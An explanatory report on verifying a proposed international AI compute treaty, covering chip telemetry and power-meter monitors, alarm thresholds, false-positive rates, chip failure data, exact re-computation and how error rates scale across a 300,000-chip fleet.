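# Alarm thresholds and false-positive rates in verifying a treaty on AI computing

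## What a compute treaty would monitor and what counts as an alarm

A compute treaty is a proposed international agreement to slow or limit the development of artificial intelligence by restricting what states and companies may do with the chips it runs on. ("Compute" means processing power.) No such treaty is in force as of December 2026, but researchers have written drafts, and a few have begun to test instruments that could check whether a signatory complies. Because these instruments are sometimes wrong, someone has to set an alarm threshold, which is how suspicious a reading must look before anybody acts on it. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent readings that cross this threshold.

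### What the drafts would limit

During training, many chips work together for days or months to adjust an AI model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it needs far less coordination between chips. The treaty drafts focus mainly on training.

The most concrete draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. It would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a low ceiling given that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need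 approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of existing models, the ceiling would be 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

A second limit applies to hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility and on a register that lists the location, type and number of its chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the lower rule, but hardly the upper one.

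A party could therefore cheat by doing banned work on declared chips or by using undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the task of detecting each in much the same way. The search for hidden chips would rely mostly on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and supply-chain records. Chip monitors, and so alarm thresholds, are mainly for checking that a known data centre does only what its operator has declared. Here, the operator is the party that runs the monitored chips and claims to comply, and the verifier is the party or agency that checks that claim.

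Such a treaty is still some way from adoption. Scher and colleagues write that the political will to adopt their agreement does not exist yet. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also remains a proposal. Ansari (2026) places the international schemes at the conceptual or early negotiating stage in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

### Why chips, and through which channels

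Chips are easier to monitor than code and data, which copy easily and leave little trace. Ansari gives the usual reasons: training needs buildings that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and anyone can count operations. The supply chain is also narrow. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines they require.

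Large training runs also make a datacentre's power draw rise and fall roughly once a second, because the chips compute together and then slow down to exchange results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector based on this pattern, though so far only in simulation.

A verifier could draw on these channels:

- On-chip telemetry: counters inside the chip record power, utilisation and memory use, and software infers from them whether the chip is training, the approach that Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested.
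- Current and power meters: a sensor outside the operator's control measures the electricity that one chip, a rack or a whole building draws.
- Network taps with later re-computation: devices on the data centre's cables store a timestamped fingerprint of all traffic, and the operator must later show that the declared work reproduces it, as in the design of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).
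- Attestation: the chip signs a statement about the software it is running, using a key that the manufacturer fused into it.
- Location checks: servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time the reply, which cannot travel faster than light and so puts a limit on the chip's distance.
- Inspection: people visit, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.

Only some of these monitoring methods are ready to use. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that physical inspection could start at once, given access, but that most of the technical methods they survey need years of development. Ansari notes that attestation for AI chips does not yet cover jobs that run across many chips, as all large training runs do. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the devices they describe do not exist yet or have never been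 tested against a determined attacker.

### Two overlapping curves

Telemetry and power meters only produce measurements, so deciding whether the work is prohibited takes a separate step. Software cuts the recording into short stretches called windows, often 5 to 30 seconds long, and gives each one a score, called a reading. A high score means the window looks like prohibited work.

Scores for permitted work vary because chips heat up, users send odd requests and sensors add noise. On a plot, the scores of many permitted windows form a hump, and those of prohibited work form another further to the right. The two humps tend to overlap, and when they do, any threshold will misclassify some windows. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of a single chip. Permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and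 other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The slight overlap came from the first window of each run of text generation.

Each reading has one of four outcomes, wherever the threshold is set. Suppose permitted and prohibited readings follow normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, with their centres three standard deviations apart, and the threshold is measured in standard deviations above the centre of the permitted curve. A threshold of 1.5 is then halfway between the centres, and a threshold of 3 is at the centre of the prohibited curve.

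| Outcome | Threshold at 1.5 | Threshold at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted work, flagged (false positive) | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Permitted work, passed | 93.3% | 99.87% |
| Prohibited work, flagged (detection) | 93.3% | 50% |
| Prohibited work, passed (miss) | 6.7% | 50% |

The stricter setting cuts false positives by a factor of fifty. It also lets half of the prohibited windows through. Other settings give other pairs, and all the pairs together trace a curve, the receiver operating characteristic or ROC curve. Here its equation is

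detection rate = Φ(3 − z), where false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(z).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the threshold z. A verifier who allows only one false positive in a million readings must set z at about 4.75, and will then catch only about 4% of prohibited windows.

Moving the threshold only moves the verifier to another point on this curve. To reduce both kinds of error, the verifier has to move the humps further apart, using a better sensor, a longer recording, or several readings taken together. The area under the curve is a common summary of it, and equals the chance that a random prohibited window scores higher than a random permitted one. An area of 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. In this example the area is 0.98, which is high but still compatible with the 4% above.

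In practice, researchers fix one error rate and measure the other. Kimpson and colleagues compare the hypothesis that a facility is running its declared work with the hypothesis that a training run has replaced it. They set the threshold so that 1% of simulated recordings of permitted work exceed it, then count how many simulated training runs exceed it. Their benchmark is the Neyman–Pearson optimum, the highest detection rate any test could reach at the same false-positive rate.

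The permitted curve is easier to learn than the prohibited one, because a verifier can record permitted work and use the recordings as the monitor's reference. Kimpson needed no examples of cheating to set his threshold, which was the score that 5% of a set of permitted windows exceeded. The operator largely controls the prohibited curve. If the operator disguises training well enough to bring the curves' centres from three standard deviations apart to one, a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the original centres, detects 31% of cheating instead of 93%. The false-positive rate stays the same, and the verifier sees no sign that detection has fallen. A verifier can therefore promise a false-positive rate in advance, provided the reference is honest and complete, but any detection rate depends on an assumption about how the operator cheats.

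### Flag, alarm and allegation

Everyday speech would use "alarm" for several quite different events, and a good deal of the trouble with thresholds comes from running them together.

A flag is one automated reading that crosses a threshold. Nobody need act on it, or even see it.

An alarm occurs when one or more flags meet an agreed rule, and it obliges someone to investigate. Kimpson's monitor, for example, scores overlapping five-second windows, one starting each second. It raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows are flagged, so a single flag is not enough. The alarm ends after five unflagged windows.

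Only a state or agency, not an instrument, can make an allegation, which is a formal claim that someone has broken the treaty. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a government that doubts another's compliance first notifies it, and the other government has five days to explain itself. If the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can go as far as military strikes on AI hardware.

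An alarm can be accurate without being an allegation that the treaty was broken. Kimpson's score measures how far a window departs from the declared work, so an undeclared physics simulation would set it off just as hidden training would. A classifier fitted to examples of training, like Rahman and Tajdari's, has a narrower target and may not flag the simulation. Kimpson compares his alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspection system. An anomaly is a departure from what the inspectors expected, which starts an inquiry and may turn out to have a legitimate cause.

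Flags and alarms also need different units. The false-positive rate is a share of readings. The false-alarm rate is the number of alarms per unit of time, such as a day, when nothing prohibited is happening. It depends on the sensor, the number of chips the verifier watches, and the alarm rule. Many papers, including that of Kimpson and colleagues, use "false-alarm rate" for both. Detection probability is the chance that a violation of a given size raises an alarm within a given time, so the figure means little unless both are stated.

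The base rate is how common violations are before anyone takes a reading. The predictive value is the share of flags or alarms that turn out to be real violations. It depends on the base rate as much as on the instrument, because if no one is cheating, every alarm is false, even with an excellent sensor.

### A fleet of 300,000 chips

The worked examples from here on use one imaginary fleet of 300,000 monitored chips, about the number at one very large site. Sherwood News' *Clash of the titans* lists 230,000 chips at one of Elon Musk's data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, and a planned 550,000 at a second, Colossus 2.

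Published data-centre sizes often measure computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, uses H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak performance of one H100, so a newer chip counts for more than one. By that measure the largest site in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, at 760,000. Epoch projected 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in July and about a million each for Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, by November. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. A worldwide treaty would cover far more than one site of this size, so the example fleet is, if anything, small.

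The fleet is still large enough to break the draft's main limit quickly. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years for 16 H100s assumes that the chips run at half their peak speed. At that speed, if the work divided evenly, 300,000 H100s would pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under an hour, and 1% of them, or 3,000 chips, would need about four days. Real runs lose some efficiency as they grow, but a verifier mainly needs the order of magnitude. A serious violation can occupy a small fraction of the fleet for less than a week.

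With one reading per chip every five seconds, the same fleet produces about five billion readings a day, so even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce about 5,000 flags a day. Inspectors could not keep up if each flag became an alarm. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) in any one country per year. People who receive hundreds of false alarms for every real one tend to stop checking them. Worse, a government that already distrusts its rival may believe a false alarm and accuse the rival of a violation, under a treaty that permits force.

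A verifier can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more violations. An operator using the 3,000 chips would have a good chance of finishing the four-day training run before anyone asked a question, and could carry the model away on a few storage drives.

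## How often chip monitors raise false alarms

Nobody has yet run a treaty monitor on a working data centre, so its false-positive rate is unknown, and one in a million may be optimistic. The evidence so far comes from data-centre operators, who publish how often their chips break or miscalculate, and from a few researchers, who have tested monitors on small numbers of chips and counted the monitors' mistakes.

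### Broken chips

When a chip fails during permitted work, its power draw drops sharply or its telemetry stops. This doesn't look like hidden training, but a verifier can hardly ignore it, because an operator could unplug a sensor to hide training and blame a fault. Many breakdowns would therefore raise some kind of flag.

The usual reference point is Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs (GPUs are the type of chip that does most AI work). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. That is about 0.0005 per chip per day, or about 140 a day in the example fleet. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, the memory attached to them caused 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Only three interruptions required significant manual work by engineers, and software handled the rest.

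Most newer figures are of the same order of magnitude. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It also reports one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times the smaller job's rate per GPU if each server holds eight. The larger system spans several buildings and has more network equipment that can fail, which may explain part of the difference. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 newer B200 chips.

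*SIGMA* (2025) describes an outlier: a cluster of more than 1,600 AI chips, all of a recently introduced type, which averaged 5.52 disruptions a day in its first phase of use.

| Fleet | Failures per chip-day | Per day in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 H100s (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 0.0005 | 140 |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 0.0003 | 90 |
| 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 0.0008 | 240 |
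| 504 B200s (Lablup) | 0.0006 | 180 |
| 1,600 newly deployed chips (*SIGMA*) | 0.003 | 1,000 |

These figures are rough guides. They mostly count stopped jobs, so they leave out faults that a job survived. They also come largely from training, whereas under a treaty the chips would mainly run inference, which may wear them differently. The last row shows the risk of calibrating a monitor on a mature fleet and keeping the same settings after the operator installs a new generation of chips.

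A single fault can also produce many flags. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 855 days of logs from 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois and found that a failing chip often logs the same error repeatedly. To avoid counting one fault many times, they merged identical errors from the same GPU that came within five seconds of each other. One memory error, however, persisted for 17 days because nobody had noticed it and reset the chip. GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time on average. At that rate, about 1,500 chips in the example fleet would be out of service at any moment.

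Other faults leave a chip running but slow it down. Lablup's operators noticed such chips only by comparing speeds between sessions, because the hardware reported no error. A monitor that relies on the rhythm of a chip's power draw might well flag such a chip, and the chip's error log would not explain the slowdown.

Hardware faults tend to recur in the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job, although some of those exclusions were precautions. A verifier could keep a history for each chip and ask the operator to replace any that repeatedly trigger alarms. It should not just ignore alarms from those chips, because an operator could use the same chips for hidden work every time.

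### Wrong answers from working chips

Some defective chips keep running at full speed but occasionally produce a wrong number without any sign of an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Meta (2025) puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the random bit flips that used to be the main worry.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues report a similar figure for Google's fleet in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025). About 1,000 of every million chips corrupt data, and the rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven hardware platforms. The true rates may be higher because the tests miss some bad chips. The team also built checks into thousands of training jobs and counted the errors from AI chips already known to be defective. The median was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours,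 or one every 45 days for each defective chip.

On those figures, the example fleet would contain about 300 such chips, which together would produce around seven wrong outputs a day. The real total could be much higher, because the median gives little information about the worst chips.

Most of these errors would be hard to spot by looking at the output. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. Only about 1% of the resulting corruptions were infinities or "not a number" values, which software can easily catch. The rest were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers.

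A power meter would rarely detect a defective chip that produces wrong results, but such a chip can cause a false alarm when the verifier repeats a sample of the operator's work and compares results. An honest operator might struggle to prove that a faulty chip caused the mismatch, and sometimes neither side will be able to confirm it. Mitra and colleagues report that when Google sent selected defective chips back to their makers for diagnosis, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases. At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, but individual investigations took from several hours to several days.

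### Rounding differences and exact re-computation

Even two healthy chips can give different results for the same sum, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

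A GPU splits long sums into pieces and adds the pieces in parallel. The split depends on the chip model, the software version and the batch size (the number of requests the chip handles together). A verifier who re-runs honest work under slightly different conditions will therefore get slightly different numbers. The verifier can accept approximate matches, but this requires another threshold, which has its own mismatch rate among honest outputs, and it leaves the operator some room to hide things.

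Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of this noise is avoidable. He ran language models repeatedly on rented NVIDIA GPUs, using standard software with no special settings. When he held the conditions fixed, the results were identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. He found one truly random source, an instruction called atomic addition. It lets parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In his tests it appeared only in certain routines for models with compressed weights, and for one such model, switching to another routine removed it.

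The operator would have to record five things so that a verifier could repeat the work exactly:

- the chip model
- the exact weights of the AI model
- how the work was divided among chips
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

The verifier does not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models. In a test on one part of the small model Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values.

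Nor does the verifier need to repeat everything. If the operator misreports a share *p* of its records, a random sample of *k* records includes at least one false record with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>.

If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 samples gives a 96% chance of detection. Cankaya estimates that checking this many each day would take about three server processors for the raw arithmetic, and at least ten times as many if they also have to imitate GPU rounding, which slows them down.

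Exact re-computation needs no similarity threshold, because a record either matches or does not. The remaining false alarms would come from defective chips and bad record-keeping. Defective chips should cause very few. Cankaya cites the traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models, at about two trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. At roughly 6,000 tokens per request, that is over 300 million requests. If seven of each day's requests were wrong, a daily sample of 3,200 would include a wrong one about once in 40 years. If each error spoiled a hundred requests, that would happen about once every five months. Bad record-keeping is probably the bigger worry, because one unrecorded software update could make every sampled request fail at once.

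The method has been shown only for inference on NVIDIA chips. Training often uses nondeterministic atomic additions, although Cankaya notes that deterministic substitutes exist and that leading developers already prefer them. The imitation program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token and include most of the leading models. The verifier also needs the model's weights, which developers guard closely. A perfect match shows only that the declared work was genuine. Detecting any other work on the chip requires other instruments, such as telemetry and current probes.

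### Permitted work that looks like training

Telemetry and current probes raise a different kind of false alarm, in which the hardware works properly but the software that interprets the readings misclassifies permitted work as training. Three experiments from 2026 give an idea of how often this happens, although none took place in a working data centre.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, reading nine built-in counters once a second. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They fitted a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, and tested it on runs not used to fit it. With 30-second windows, it was right 98.2% of the time and had a false-positive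 rate of 3.06%.

The second number matters more to a verifier, because most of the recordings were of training, while almost all the work in a compliant fleet is permitted. At 3.06%, a chip doing permitted work all day would produce about 88 flags over the day's 2,880 half-minutes.

That figure may not hold at a real site, where the mix of work would be different. Unfamiliar work seems to cause most of the difficulty. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the fitting data and tested on it, accuracy was close to 100%, presumably because the fitting data included similar work on the other eight. When they left out one type of ordinary work instead, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Hardware still matters if the fitting data come from a single GPU model. A forest fitted only to data from a consumer card often did worse than chance on data-centre chips.

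The threshold is also adjustable, because the forest estimates the probability that each window is training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training might accept more false positives than a cloud company that does not want to bother its customers.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current in the supply cable of one H200 with a probe that took ten million samples a second. They made 1,610 five-second recordings, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. On models not used to train it, their classifier sorted ordinary recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

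This result does not directly give a false-positive rate, because some of the mistakes may have been training that passed as inference, which is a miss, or inference mistaken for non-AI work, which is harmless to a verifier looking for training. The false-positive rate on the ordinary set's 420 recordings of permitted work could be anywhere from zero, if none of the mistakes were false positives, to about 7%, if all of them were.

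Both teams also tested disguised training, and detection stayed high against most disguises but fell below half against the hardest unfamiliar ones.

Training a monitor to catch disguised work can make it raise more false alarms on honest work. Kimpson ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings. The version trained only on ordinary work wrongly flagged 2.4% of the windows in which a chip was reading users' prompts. The version that also learned from examples of disguised training flagged all of them. A verifier could not have known in advance, by examining either classifier, which result to expect.

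Kimpson's own monitor learns only from permitted work. He collected 23.4 hours of recordings for it on a single H200, using one small model of 168 million parameters. On the test day, he hid bursts of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes among ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

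The chip sat idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours, and the alarm came during that time. The chip generated text for only 0.475 hours, or about 28 minutes, although generating text is much closer than idling to the workload of a busy data centre.

Kimpson reports a false-positive rate of 0.6% for text generation on the test day, or two windows out of 340. In each of his five text-generation runs, the monitor flagged only the first window, so the rate depends on how often the work starts. If the same pattern held in a data centre, a chip that restarted every hour would produce 24 times as many flags as one that restarted daily, and hardware failures are one reason work restarts.

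His three-of-five alarm rule filters out isolated flags like these. If windows were independent, a 0.6% false-positive rate would cause a false alarm in only about two of every million sets of five. But his windows overlap, so one unusual moment can affect five consecutive windows, and false alarms must be more frequent than that.

### Gaps in the reference

Kimpson's results depend on a complete and honest reference. He built it from two sets of recordings, one to train the monitor and one to choose the alarm threshold, then tested the effect of spoiling each set in turn.

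When both sets contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. It makes the monitor useless, but inspectors know at once that something is wrong and can record the missing work.

The other kind of failure is worse because it is silent. Kimpson again let the monitor learn from text generation alone, but included idle time in the recordings that set the threshold. The idle windows were unlike what the monitor had learned and scored high, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of training as well. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden bursts and raised no alarms on permitted work, so from the outside it seemed to perform excellently. Training that got into either set of recordings also caused silent failures, and for some kinds of training a few per cent was enough.

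A low false-alarm rate is therefore poor evidence that a monitor works. The verifier also has to test periodically that the monitor flags known violations. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of known, undisguised training, while the one with the raised threshold flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have shown that it was failing.

When the recordings used to set the threshold included a little training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training but completely missed a better-hidden run. A verifier who tested only with obvious violations would have concluded that the monitor worked. Kimpson recommends testing with work that resembles permitted work as closely as the hidden work would, and making the recordings under conditions in which the operator cannot train.

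A reference can also go out of date. In a rougher check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of text generation on one day. On average, they flagged 11% of the rest of the same run and 29% of the same work on other days. Some of this drift has mundane causes, such as heat. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that speed during the Llama 3 run varied by 1–2% with the time of day because midday heat slowed the chips, so a reference made in a cool week might be out of date by summer.

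### How well anyone knows the rate

A verifier measures a monitor's false-alarm rate by monitoring work it knows is permitted and counting the alarms. The recordings used for this test must be different from those used to set the threshold. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, added a rule for catching disguised training and set its threshold so that it flagged none of their permitted recordings. When they instead set the threshold using only some of the recordings and tested the rule on the rest, a few false positives appeared.

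Zero alarms in a short test also proves less than it seems to. Suppose false alarms arrive independently at a steady rate of λ an hour. The chance of seeing none in E hours is e<sup>−λE</sup>. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing no alarms satisfies

e<sup>−λE</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/E ≈ 3/E.

Kimpson saw no alarms in 0.475 hours of text generation, so the 95% upper bound on the true alarm rate is 3/0.475, or 6.3 an hour. That is about 150 a day from one chip. The true rate may also be practically zero, but the test was too short to tell.

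If some alarms do occur, the same reasoning gives a larger numerator:

| False alarms seen in E hours | 95% upper bound on the hourly rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/E |
| 1 | 4.7/E |
| 3 | 7.8/E |
| 10 | 17.0/E |

The one alarm in 8.35 idle hours gives a bound of about 0.6 an hour. For comparison, Kimpson ran a classifier fitted to examples of training. It raised three alarms in the 0.475 hours of text generation, which gives a bound of 16.3 an hour.

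The rule also applies to shares of readings. If a monitor flags none of *n* independent windows, its false-positive rate is probably below 3/*n*. Even a perfect score on Gargiulo and Kulp's 420 permitted recordings could not have shown a rate below 0.7%. To show a rate below one in a million, a verifier would need three million windows without a flag, or about 174 days of five-second windows from one chip. The windows would also have to be independent, and neighbouring windows from the same job are not.

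The size of the test also limits how precisely the miss rate can be known. Kimpson's monitor missed none of 188 hidden bursts, so its miss rate for bursts of that type is probably below 3/188, or 1.6%, again if the bursts were independent. Larger tests are feasible. Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to check a tool that finds the faulty server in a stalled training job, and it identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. A treaty verifier could test a monitor on a similar number of known violations.

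A verifier can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate faster by running it on many chips at once. To show that the rate is below one false alarm per chip-year, the verifier needs three chip-years without an alarm. That would take three years with one chip, 26 hours with 1,000 chips, and a little over five minutes with the example fleet. Three days without an alarm across the whole example fleet would support a much stricter target of one false alarm a day fleet-wide, or one per 822 chip-years.

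To tell whether an alarm was false, someone has to know whether the monitored work was permitted. The sensible time to test how often monitors raise false alarms is before the treaty takes effect, with inspectors present.

This shortcut works only for faults that affect chips one at a time. A bad software update or a cooling failure may affect every chip in the building, and watching 300,000 chips for five minutes provides only five minutes of evidence about how often such events happen. To show that fleet-wide false alarms come less than once a year, the verifier needs to monitor the whole fleet for three years without one. Monitoring more sites would shorten the wait, provided that they do not all install the same update on the same night, but adding chips at the same site would not.

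## What small error rates become across a whole fleet

Suppose for now that chips share no faults and raise false alarms at random, independently of each other. The fleet's false-alarm rate is then the rate per chip multiplied by the number of chips. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, the example fleet would produce about 34,000 false alarms an hour.

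That figure is rough, because one alarm is very little evidence about a rate. At 95% confidence, the total could be anywhere between about 900 and 190,000 an hour. But even a far better monitor would cause trouble at this scale:

| One false alarm per chip every | False alarms in the example fleet |
|---|---|
| 8.8 hours | 34,000 an hour |
| day | 12,500 an hour |
| year | 820 a day |
| 820 years | one a day |
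| 300,000 years | one a year |

If each alarm took one person an hour to check, one alarm per chip per year would keep about a hundred people busy every day.

To reach the last row with an alarm rule that acts on a single flagged window, the verifier needs an extremely low false-positive rate. Each chip produces 17,280 five-second windows a day, so the whole fleet produces about 1.9 trillion a year. If the windows are independent, one false alarm a year allows a rate per window of

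1 / (300,000 × 17,280 × 365) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>−13</sup>,

or 5 in 10 trillion. If the scores of permitted work follow a normal curve, the threshold must be about 7.1 standard deviations above its centre.

In theory, such a threshold could still catch a large violation. Suppose again that prohibited windows score three standard deviations higher than permitted ones on average. About 2 in 100,000 prohibited windows would cross the threshold, but 1,000 chips training for a day produce 17 million windows, so the verifier could expect about 330 flags. If the operator disguised the training well enough to reduce the gap to one standard deviation, the expected number would fall below 0.01. These figures rest on the uncheckable assumption that permitted scores follow an exact normal distribution even 7.1 standard deviations above the mean.

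### Why nobody can vouch for the far tail

Particle physicists have a similar problem. They usually claim a discovery only when a result lies at least five standard deviations from what known physics predicts, which would happen by chance about 3 times in 10 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) recounts that the rule began as a correction for looking in many places. In 1968 the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field's graphs produced at least 100,000 potential "bumps" a year that someone might take for new particles. By chance alone, several would exceed four standard deviations every year, but only about one every 35 years would exceed five. He advised experimenters to treat anything smaller as "only a call for a repeat of the experiment".

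Statisticians ridicule even the physicists' standard, according to *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014), because people do not know probability distributions that far into the tails. The objection is strongest for systematic errors, which come from the instrument or the method and do not average out. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives the example of physicists underestimating such errors by a factor of two, which makes an ordinary two-standard-deviation result look like an interesting four-standard-deviation one. The example fleet's threshold would require a false-positive rate about half a million times lower than the physicists' standard.

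Real errors tend to have heavier tails than the normal curve. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and laboratory testing. If the stated uncertainties were right and the errors normal, two measurements of the same quantity would disagree by more than five standard deviations about 6 times in 10 million. The actual rate was 0.7% for the properties of stable particles and 12% for tests that several laboratories ran on the same material. Some causes were hard to foresee. At one particle accelerator near Geneva, physicists traced odd variations in the magnetic field to current leaking from a local electric railway.

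Chip monitors may behave better than this, but even a much milder departure from the normal curve would make the threshold useless. Student's *t* curve with ten degrees of freedom is a bell curve with tails slightly heavier than the normal curve's but lighter than those of the curves that fitted Bailey's data. When the *t* and normal curves have the same standard deviation, both put about 5% of readings more than two standard deviations from the centre. But the *t* curve puts about 6 readings in a million more than 7.1 standard deviations above the centre, so the example fleet would produce some 32,000 false alarms a day instead of one a year.

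The little evidence from chips isn't reassuring. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next, with the same threshold. When he repeatedly resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, it ranged from 0.545 to 0.641, a large shift given that all permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68.

A verifier could rank each new window against recordings of permitted work, without assuming any probability curve. Kimpson and colleagues do this with 5,000 simulated windows, but the lowest false-positive rate this ranking can give is 1 in 5,001. To support a rate of 5 in 10 trillion by counting, the verifier would need about 6 trillion windows of permitted work, or three years of recordings from the whole fleet.

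Taking fewer readings is easier. Kimpson and colleagues score the power draw of an entire site in five-minute windows, which gives about 105,000 readings a year from one meter. A limit of one false alarm a year would then allow a false-positive rate of about 1 in 105,000, which corresponds to a threshold of 4.3 standard deviations on a normal curve. But a small violation is harder to see in a whole site's power draw. In their simulations the hidden run took up 90% of the computing load's peak power, whereas 1,000 chips are a third of one per cent of the example fleet.

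### What share of flags would be real

An inspector who receives a flag needs to know how likely it is to be real. Let V mean that a chip is doing prohibited work today, and F that the monitor flags it today. The chance of both is P(F | V) × P(V), where P(F | V) is the chance of a flag given a violation. Flags also come from permitted work, with chance P(F | not V) × P(not V). The predictive value is the first quantity as a share of the two together, which is Bayes' rule:

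P(V | F) = P(F | V) P(V) / [P(F | V) P(V) + P(F | not V) P(not V)].

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a violation is under way in the example fleet on a given day, and that any violation involves 1,000 chips. The monitor reads each chip once a day, flags 99% of chips doing prohibited work, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A violation would produce about 990 real flags, so the expected number of real flags is 1% of 990, or 9.9. The expected number of false flags is about 300, so only about 3% of flags are real.

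The result is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. In each row below, only one of them changes:

| Change | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2% |
| 10% chance of a violation | 25% |
| 10,000 chips in the violation | 25% |
| 100 chips in the violation | 0.3% |
| 100% detection | 3.2% |
| 50% detection | 1.6% |
| 1% false-positive rate | 0.3% |
| 0.01% false-positive rate | 25% |
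| 0.001% false-positive rate | 77% |

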